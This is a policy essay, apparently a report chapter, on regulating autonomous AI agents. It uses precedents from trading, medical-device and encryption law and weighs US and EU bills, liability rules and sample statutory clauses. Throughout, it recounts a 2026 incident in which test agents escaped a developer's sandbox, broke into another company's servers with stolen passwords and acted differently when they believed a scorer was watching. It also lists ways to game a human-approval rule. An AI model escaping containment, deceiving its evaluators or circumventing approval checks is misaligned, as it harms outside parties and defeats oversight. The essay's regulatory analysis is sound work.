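Trading software can lose money far faster than a person can notice. The main US safeguard is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to broker-dealers that can send orders straight to an exchange. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, these firms must establish, document and maintain controls that are reasonably designed to manage the risks of that access. The broker itself must control them, so a customer's algorithm can't reach the exchange without passing through them. The SEC therefore doesn't need to find and license everyone who writes a trading algorithm.

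The rule had been in effect for about a year when Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC (2013) traced the loss to the firm's order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the market. In 2005, Knight had moved a piece of code, which broke a function that was no longer meant to be used but was still in the router. In late July 2012, staff installed new code incorrectly, and certain orders began to trigger the old function. It could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.

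In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August, the router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares. According to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails identifying an error in the router. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had never designed the messages as alerts. OpenAI's staff made a comparable mistake with the scanning alert of June 2026. While trying to repair the router, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven of eight servers where it had been installed correctly, which spread the fault.

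The SEC found that Knight had no control to compare orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had not linked the account that received the trades to its automated limits on financial exposure, and it lacked adequate written guidance for employees on responding to a serious incident. It had reviewed its controls, mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A company reviewing an agent's permissions could easily make the same mistake by checking that each barrier works without asking what the agent could do if one failed.

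Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was the first under the rule and came to less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. The loss was the greater punishment, since Knight needed emergency funding within days and merged with a competitor the following year. Trading is an unusually favourable case for regulation because a firm whose algorithm goes wrong usually bears the loss itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the damage fell on that company, which had no say in the test. A penalty as small as Knight's would do little to deter a developer whose mistakes mainly harm others.

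The European Union went further and specified one of the controls. Under its MiFID II directive and technical standards known as RTS 6, investment firms that trade by algorithm have had to maintain a "kill functionality" since January 2018. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. Compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who has it. Other provisions require tests before deployment, a yearly self-assessment and real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of the event.

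The kill function cancels orders but doesn't reverse trades. Many of Knight's orders turned into trades almost at once, so the firm would also have had to stop the router from sending more. Similarly, revoking an agent's credentials prevents it from deleting more files, but those it has already deleted are lost unless somebody kept a backup.

An error at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022 tested these rules, which the UK had kept after leaving the EU. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had overridden a pop-up listing 711 warnings, most of them visible only by scrolling down. Two regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024.

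Here the automatic block stopped more than half of the order, while the warning stopped none of it. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, described in the previous section, had a similar result. The cancellation also worked, because a person noticed within minutes, when over 99% of what had reached the algorithm was still unsold. An agent that runs overnight would need an automatic trigger.

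### Medical software that changes after approval

Agents change often, and the previous section did not resolve how a certificate could remain valid after an update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a partial answer.

Manufacturers need the FDA's clearance or approval before they can sell most medical devices that carry significant risk. If they later make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, they normally have to apply again. This worked fairly well for hardware. But machine-learning software can improve whenever its maker retrains it on new data, and applying again each time would delay improvements for months. Since December 2022, a statute has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change covered by the plan without applying again.

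According to the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific modifications it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data it will use and the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together.

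Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, but to release a new version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the last on a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms. A version for children would fall outside the plan and require a new application, and selling it without one would be illegal. The FDA can inspect the manufacturer's records to see whether it followed the protocol. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

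An autonomy certificate could work the same way. The issuer would approve a list of future changes, such as minor updates to a tool or access to another folder, and the tests the developer must run before each one. Even a product that changes as often as Claude Code could then keep a valid certificate between major releases. A new, more capable model would still need a full assessment, because it could change almost anything the agent does. The method is best suited to agents with a narrow purpose. A stroke detector's error rate can be measured on its one task, but a general agent can face tasks that nobody listed.

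In February 2020, the FDA accepted an early plan for software that guides users through taking ultrasound images of the heart. There is still little public evidence on whether such plans keep devices safe over many updates or mainly get updates to patients sooner.

A bigger weakness of the system is that some software never reaches the FDA. Since 2016, US law has exempted some programs that advise clinicians, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. One program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that, in a test at one university hospital, the program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. An exemption for agents "under human review"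 would risk the same problem, because people rarely read what they approve.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Officials readily allowed programs with short keys, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to break one using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines.

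Big companies obeyed the export rules on encryption. Netscape, for instance, made one version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and another with weaker 40-bit keys for everyone else. It had products to sell, and prosecutors could easily find it.

The rules had much less effect on free software. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it was soon in use abroad. The US government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

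The authorities also struggled to define an export. In 1994, the State Department allowed an engineer to export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but not a floppy disk with the same code. PGP's supporters took advantage of this distinction by publishing the source code as books and shipping them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Developers outside the US could also write their own encryption software. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. By then, US export controls were denying foreign customers American encryption, but those customers could get strong encryption elsewhere.

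Meanwhile, the government was losing in court over the rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that a licence requirement amounts to censorship in advance. A district judge agreed in 1996, and again in 1997 after the government moved licensing to the Commerce Department. In May 1999, an appeals panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences, without firm deadlines or proper review by a court.

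The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision in Bernstein's case a few months later so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. The government then changed the rules, so the hearing never took place. The case therefore didn't settle that code is speech, although people often cite it for that. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but didn't decide whether the export controls violated it.

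The new rules of January 2000 allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government of its location. Some controls remained, including those on exports to embargoed countries.

The old controls did harm after they ended. Many websites still supported the weak export keys for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that forced modern connections to fall back on those keys. The policy had restricted law-abiding companies and left their customers, including Americans, less secure, while people who wanted strong encryption could download it. A badly designed limit on agents could have a similar effect if it weakened defenders' tools and left attackers free to use any open-weight model.

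### The conditions under which the rules held

The rules in driving, trading and medicine rely on the same four elements. The first is a licensed party that can be identified and has a business to lose. The second is a gate the software must pass before it can have any effect, which is access to a public road, access to an exchange, or market approval. The third is a test that determines what may pass, and the fourth is a record of what the software did and who was responsible. Where one of these elements was weak, the rule was weak too. Knight was a licensed party at a well-guarded gate, but nobody outside the firm had tested its controls. The sepsis program bypassed market approval altogether.

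The encryption controls had some of the same elements. Netscape was as easy to regulate as any broker, the length of a key is simple to check, and licence applications left a written record. But the border failed as a gate, because officials can seize physical goods there, while a file can cross in seconds and its sender keeps a copy. Once PGP was abroad, no later decision about Zimmermann could bring it back. The other elements then mattered little, because someone who downloaded the program in Norway did not need a licence.

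The type of rule also mattered. The Automated Vehicles Act and the market access rule regulate the use of software in a particular place, while the encryption controls regulated its distribution, which gave Bernstein his free-speech argument. A ban on publishing model weights could face the same objection in the US. The government would have a better reply than it had in the 1990s, because the 1999 panel relied on programmers reading source code, and nobody can read weights that way. No court has settled the question. A rule on which agents may log in to a bank would largely avoid the free-speech objection.

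Interface, which wants to apply the Act's approach to agents, acknowledges that no authorisation scheme exists specifically for them. Building one would require all four elements, which are much more available in some test cases than in others.

| Test case | Licensed party | Gate | Test | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deployed agent oversteps its permissions | Available: the developer and the operator are both known | Partial: the services where the agent has an account can refuse it, but the open web can't | Feasible before release and after listed changes | Available if the operator or provider keeps logs |
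| 2. Agent escapes a developer's test | Available: the developer | Weak: only the developer's own sandbox | Has to come before the risky test, and cover the sandbox too | Available, but somebody has to read them in time |
| 3. Hostile operator, open-weight model | Missing: the operator won't apply, and the developer has lost control | Partial: hosting companies and the services under attack | Easy to evade, since the operator can alter the model afterwards | Only those of hosts and victims |
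| 4. Self-sovereign agent | Missing, unless the law makes hosts responsible | Partial: hosting and payment companies | Nobody to submit the agent | Only those of hosts, payment companies and victims |

The escape from a developer's test is harder to regulate than it looks. The developer is a well-known company with plenty to lose, but in all three successful precedents the main check comes when the software enters public use. That check would not have applied to the internal research model behind most of the July attack. Legislators would have to require permission for dangerous internal tests, much as a carmaker needs a permit to test a driverless car on a public road.

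Hostile operators and self-sovereign agents pose a problem similar to encryption, because nobody can recall published weights. But regulators have more leverage over agents because of the computing power they need. PGP ran on any home computer of its day, and its users needed nothing further from anyone. A capable agent needs a lot of computing power for as long as it runs, and most people who want that much have to rent it. Regulators can identify and locate the companies that rent out computers, and those companies can switch a machine off. This leverage will shrink as smaller models become more capable, because more operators will be able to run agents on hardware they own.

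## Writing an autonomy limit into law

The proposals for limiting agents differ mainly in which event triggers the rule. The trigger can be a developer building an agent, releasing a model, or using a model to improve the next one, or it can be an operator putting an agent to work. This choice largely determines which rogue agents a rule covers. A duty that begins at release would not have covered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release.

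The European Union already has binding rules that cover some agents. The United States mostly has bills, and any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse.

### Banning the most autonomous agents

The simplest limit is a ban on agents above a certain level of autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025) argues for such a ban. Mitchell, Ghosh and their two coauthors all worked at Hugging Face, and they published the paper more than a year before rogue agents broke into the company's servers.

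Their scale has five levels, based on how much the model controls what a program does. At the first level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths a developer has written; at the third, it picks a tool and its settings; at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, which they call fully autonomous, it writes new code and runs it. Only this level would be prohibited.

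They draw the line there because developers control the code that an agent can use only up to the fourth level. Developers can prevent such an agent from contacting outsiders by blocking that function, but an agent that writes its own code can write the missing function itself. Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. They found that the benefits grow along with the risks for some values, including efficiency, while the risks grow for privacy, safety and security. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms.

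This analysis draws on research, product marketing and news reports, and it doesn't measure how much harm agents do at each level. The claim about benefits is also outdated. Companies such as Nuro now have agents write and run code all night, and they would lose that work under a ban. Mitchell and colleagues argue that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit, which is plausible where a person can make a useful decision partway through. But most people approve nearly everything an agent asks for, so requiring them to approve each step could prevent the overnight work while adding little safety.

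The definition of full autonomy causes more trouble. The paper's table of levels classes any agent that creates and executes code as fully autonomous. A ban based on that definition would make Claude Code illegal even if it asked for permission before every command. The paper's text uses a narrower definition, which requires the agent to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Almost any developer could deny building such an agent, since every sandbox is a predefined constraint. Even OpenAI's agents were in a sandbox before they escaped. A workable ban would have to refer to something an inspector can observe before anything goes wrong, such as which actions an agent can take without human involvement.

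Other bans target capability. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar describes the target as AI too powerful for humans to control. This threshold is even harder to apply, because nobody knows how to establish in advance that a model has crossed it. The term also has no settled legal meaning. The Ukrainian news site inshe.tv reports that a US presidential order required a definition of superintelligence within two months.

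### Permission to build, permission to release

A narrower approach forbids only those agents that nobody can show to be safe. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article whose co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, applies this approach to long-term planning agents, which choose between plans according to how well each is expected to serve a goal over a long period.

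Cohen and colleagues argue that tests can't establish the safety of a sufficiently capable agent of this kind. If a test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, the test is dangerous. If it doesn't, the agent may recognise this and behave well during the test, so a good result proves little. They therefore propose that governments prohibit such agents and monitor the resources needed to build them, such as large amounts of computing power.

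The Hugging Face incident partly supports both halves of the argument. The agents escaped from a test of a dangerous ability, and they behaved differently because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts. But the dilemma is less strict for today's agents than for the ones Cohen and colleagues have in mind. A better sandbox might have contained the agents, and OpenAI learned a lot from the logs. It is also unclear where to draw the line, since any agent that works for days plans ahead to some extent. Computing power is a measurable substitute, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less of it.

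US bills mostly focus on the release of models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of the models the bill covers would have to give the National Security Agency access before the first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, they could deploy the model anyway. This protects developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

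The bill would replace a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of 2 June asks agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model, and expressly rules out mandatory licences. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement with the president on independent checks of their most powerful models. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

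A review before release is probably the last useful chance to address the risks of an open-weight model. It would therefore offer some protection against hostile operators, the third test case, but only for models whose developers are subject to US law. A separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but criminals could still download them.

A law can let the authorities shut down a model whether or not it has been released. Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the July attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a "kill switch" bill ready. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order risky models shut down or restricted, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would instead let a court stop a model that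 threatened more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, according to inshe.tv. A court would protect better against arbitrary orders but would presumably be slower. Neither power helps until somebody knows which model to stop, which took nine days in July.

### A duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a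 machine. Another article requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

The duties are sensible, but the EU has postponed them. They were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Providers will mostly assess their own compliance, and national authorities can inspect them afterwards.

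The scope is a bigger problem for anyone worried about rogue agents, because the ability to delete everything does not by itself make an agent that manages email or cleans up code high-risk. Article 14 also requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that they approve each action, so an agent that runs all night while a trained employee watches a dashboard could comply at the highest autonomy level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

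The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. These duties already apply. According to inshe.tv, the EU's AI Office began its first checks under the Act on 14 October because agents had escaped from their developers' control.

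This is the closest any binding law comes to covering the second test case, an agent that escapes a developer's test. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could argue that the exemption covers a failed sandbox around an unreleased model. The authorities could reply that it stopped applying once the agents were acting on other people's servers.

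Some countries and sectors go further. Italy has introduced prison sentences of up to five years when companies fail to ensure the safety and human oversight of an AI system, or up to eight if state security is at risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, has adopted 12 rules for agents in finance, including human approval before a risky operation. The UK's financial regulator is preparing rules that would give each agent a defined identity and limits on what it may do. The same Ukrainian overview describes all three measures only briefly, and much will depend on what counts as "risky". Still, banks are a good place to start, because they already need permission to operate and must keep records for inspectors.

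### Guidance and technical standards

Singapore issued guidance instead of a law. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations restrict an agent's tools, access and autonomy before they deploy it, and decide which actions need a person's approval. It also recommends keeping named people accountable, testing and monitoring agents, and telling users what the agents can do. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework, but a government can revise guidance much faster than a statute, and a careful operator can use it immediately.

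The main US proposal of this type is the Stop Rogue AI Act, another bill by Gottheimer and Lawler. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Axios article on Congressman Mike Lawler's website, describes its details. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. Under these standards, organisations would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents, verify what the agents do, and record it in logs that nobody can secretly alter. Federal civilian agencies would have to apply the standards, and companies bidding for new federal contracts would face pressure to meet them. The standards would be voluntary for everyone else.

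The bill addresses a real gap, because an employee can start an agent, or a supplier can build one into its software, without the organisation's knowledge. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) quotes Gottheimer saying that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". This is an exaggeration, because the bill's standards, unlike a driver's licence, are optional. They would help most with deployed agents that overstep their permissions. They could also help the victims of other agents. A hostile operator won't register its agent, but a network owner who has a list of everything that belongs there can more easily spot an agent that isn't on it.

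A related bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, could work against stricter limits. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but rely on voluntary standards for AI security. It would also prevent states from passing their own laws on how companies develop frontier models (the most capable ones), though states could still regulate a model after deployment. So a state could require approval for an agent's bank transfers, but probably not a permit for a dangerous internal test.

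### Limits on AI that improves AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, proposes federal legislation that begins earlier. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. His outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, and has five elements:

- Companies assess the risks every time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
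- Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve the capabilities of future models.
- The authorities can block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

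The first and last elements would cover an unreleased model like the one behind the July attack. The waiting period is more unusual, because it limits agents by type of work. A new model could still write customers' software, for example, but for 60 to 90 days it couldn't do research that makes its successors more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish report, mentions narrow exemptions for safety and alignment tests.

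The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. The wait would give people some time to find any dangerous tendencies in a new model before it could influence the next one.

The proposed waiting period would not gain much time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for the arrival of superintelligence. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so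 they don't independently confirm each other. The delay is short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

Lifland's estimate also generously assumes that every incremental improvement triggers a wait. The proposal applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of small upgrades and claim that none was significant. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could at least measure.

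Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, and its wording shows how hard such a rule is to check. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and finds the period hopelessly short. The restriction begins "after training" a model that advances the frontier, and it forbids research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models. Anthropic decides when training has ended, whether the model advances the frontier, and which projects are exempt as safety work. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic decides what is exempt and that outsiders can't see whether it keeps its promise. A single project can easily serve both safety and capabilities. Better tools for monitoring agents, for instance, make it safer to run more of them on research.

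Embedded evaluators could check some of this from inside the companies. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also expects companies to game the required risk reports if they want to, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law, alongside the policy it actually follows.

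### What each option reaches

| Option | What triggers the duty | Who checks | Test cases it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on full autonomy (Mitchell and colleagues) | Building an agent that writes and runs code beyond set constraints | Nobody specified | 1 and 2, if the definition holds |
| Ban on untestable planning agents (Cohen and colleagues) | Building one, with resources as the warning sign | A regulator | 2, and 3 if it stops the model before publication |
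| American AI Security Act | First release, or deployment after a substantial modification | The NSA | 1 and 3, but only before release |
| "Kill switch" bill | A finding that a model is too dangerous | The Department of Homeland Security | 1 and 2, once somebody has identified the model |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Selling or using a high-risk system | The provider, then national authorities | 1, in the listed uses |
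| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a very large model on the EU market | The AI Office | 1, 3 before publication, and possibly 2 |
| Singapore's framework | None, since it is voluntary | The organisation itself | 1 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Running agents as a federal agency, or bidding for a federal contract | Federal agencies | 1, and it helps victims notice the others |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Training a significantly more capable model | A qualified agency, perhaps with embedded evaluators | 2, in part |

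None of them directly reaches the fourth case, the self-sovereign agent, except by preventing someone from building or releasing it in the first place.

### A sample clause, and how to get around it

Most of these proposals leave the actual limit on an agent's actions to a regulator or a standards body. Suppose a legislature wrote one itself:

> An operator must not allow an AI agent to take a consequential action unless a person has approved it. A consequential action is one that deletes data, transfers money, changes access rights or sends confidential information outside the organisation.

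A company that wants its agent to reorganise the billing system overnight could comply with this limit in several ways without making anything safer, even though the limit looks strict.

1. At six in the evening, a manager approves "all actions necessary to complete the task". The clause doesn't require a separate approval for each action.
2. The company pays one person to answer 600 requests per shift, far too many to read with care.
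3. The agent asks to run a script with an uninformative name. The reviewer approves the script, and the script deletes the records.
4. The agent overwrites a file with blank text, which is arguably an edit. The false murder tip would also have been legal, since it is none of the four listed actions.

A second draft could close most of these gaps:

> 1. An operator must not give an AI agent the means to take an action that is irreversible or affects anyone outside the organisation until a named person has seen its expected effects and approved it.
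> 2. If nobody responds to a request for approval, the agent must leave its work in a safe state and stop.
> 3. The operator must record all requests and responses, and must regularly insert dangerous requests to test whether reviewers refuse them.

The first paragraph replaces the list with two general properties. It applies to the agent's access, so telling the agent to behave well isn't enough to comply. The second borrows from Britain's rules for self-driving cars. The third makes Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands a routine inspection. A regulator would set a pass mark, and an operator whose reviewers approved too many of the planted requests would have to send reviewers fewer requests or restrict the agent further.

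The clause in the new draft would make a customer-service agent nearly useless, because every email it sends affects outsiders. The regulator could exempt routine messages, but that exemption would become the next loophole. The clause would restrict software development much less. An agent can write and test code all night in an isolated copy, where everything is reversible, and a person can approve the result in the morning. The clause therefore preserves more of the value of autonomous work than a ban on agents that run code would.

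This draft still leaves a gap, because an agent that finds a password in a neighbouring file gains access that the operator never knowingly gave it. Legislators could make the operator responsible for any credentials the agent can reach, but checking that requires technical controls as well as a statute. A hostile operator would ignore the law under either draft.

### Competition between countries

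A common objection to any limit is that rivals won't adopt it. Lawler uses this argument in favour of his own bill. According to IANS, he said that "a pause is not a safeguard" and that if the United States slows down while others speed up, the result is someone else's AI. US officials pressed the other G20 countries in September to take a hands-off approach to AI. Amodei also rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

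Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, so domestic rules can't be enough and the two countries need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the US is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. His plan depends on China's response, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

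The objection that limits help rivals is much stronger against limits on development than against limits on use. A developer that stops training may lose its lead. A country that requires human approval for agents in its hospitals and banks can apply the rule to foreign agents too, so its developers lose no ground to foreign rivals in the domestic market. The rule might reduce productivity, but it would affect every competitor in that market equally. The objection therefore applies more to a long pause or waiting period than to Article 14 or the sample clause.

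### Whether any rule can prevent self-sovereign agents

Dean Ball, who considers self-sovereign agents inevitable, writes in Hyperdimensional that neither a ban on open-weight models nor any other regulation will solve the problem. He also thinks outlawing all such agents could make things worse, because an agent that can't earn money legally still has to pay for its computing, and crime would be one of the few ways left to do so. He compares this to the war on drugs.

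Ball instead proposes giving every agent a persistent identifier, like a US Social Security number, that links it to a responsible person or marks it as having none. Businesses could refuse to deal with ownerless agents that break the law, and the authorities could freeze those agents' assets. Ownerless agents that obey the law could continue to work, though Ball would restrict their access to some things by default, including real estate and construction machinery. People would keep the right to speak anonymously online, but nobody could rent large amounts of computing power anonymously.

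Rules probably can't prevent every self-sovereign agent, but they can still make a difference. A criminal penalty would deter at least some of the wealthy people who have told Ball they plan to release such agents, because they can be identified and found, and have money to lose. Ball's own proposed ban on anonymous access to large-scale computing is also a regulation, and it would make it harder for an agent to find somewhere to run. Delaying these agents would also give defenders time to build the identification system that Ball says barely exists.

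The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to turn to crime even if they are legal, because honest online work will barely pay them enough to survive. If he is right, a ban would push fewer of them into crime than he fears. But it would remove any reason for a law-abiding agent to identify itself. That is a good argument for regulating the companies that host and pay agents before trying to outlaw the agents.

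A law that reduced the number of releases would not necessarily reduce the number of agents proportionally, because an agent can copy itself. If the law stopped nine out of ten releases, copies of the tenth agent could in principle make up the difference, as long as they could pay for the computing power they used.

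## Holding developers and operators liable

A government can let companies run agents as they see fit and make the developer or operator pay for any harm, instead of limiting the agents in advance. Governments already handle most business risks this way. The operator decides which precautions are worth their cost, and nobody has to define an autonomy level or inspect an agent before it starts.

The White House prefers to rely on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also thinks existing liability laws work better than new rules. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and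 repair the damage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The policy works only if existing law makes somebody liable. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable. He is probably right about criminal liability for an attack like the one in July. Victims who want compensation have more options, but all are uncertain.

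### Intent in computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

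In the Hugging Face case, the access was clearly unauthorised. But a court can't convict an AI agent, so a prosecutor would need a person or company that intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI asked for the agent to do it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

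Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. The comparison shows how odd the gap in liability is but doesn't close it, because an employee has intentions that a prosecutor can prove, and US law often holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit on the job.

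Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance. More incidents have followed. By early August, Anthropic had disclosed that its models got into the production systems of three organisations during security tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents.

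Still, knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that a particular agent is breaking into a particular computer. Kajunju's argument would be stronger in a case where staff saw an attack on an outsider and let it continue. OpenAI's staff did let a test continue after an alert in June, but at that point the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network.

LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* instead proposes placing legal duties on the agents themselves. Courts would then not have to ask whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. That question is hard to answer when an agent does something a human could hardly do, such as working as one of hundreds of copies that share stolen passwords. But the agent would still have no money, so the law would also have to specify who pays when it breaches its duties.

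### Negligence and the chain of responsibility

Negligence doesn't require intent. The victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. Keith (2026) sets out these requirements in *Panel*, a report on a discussion among legal and technology experts in Washington.

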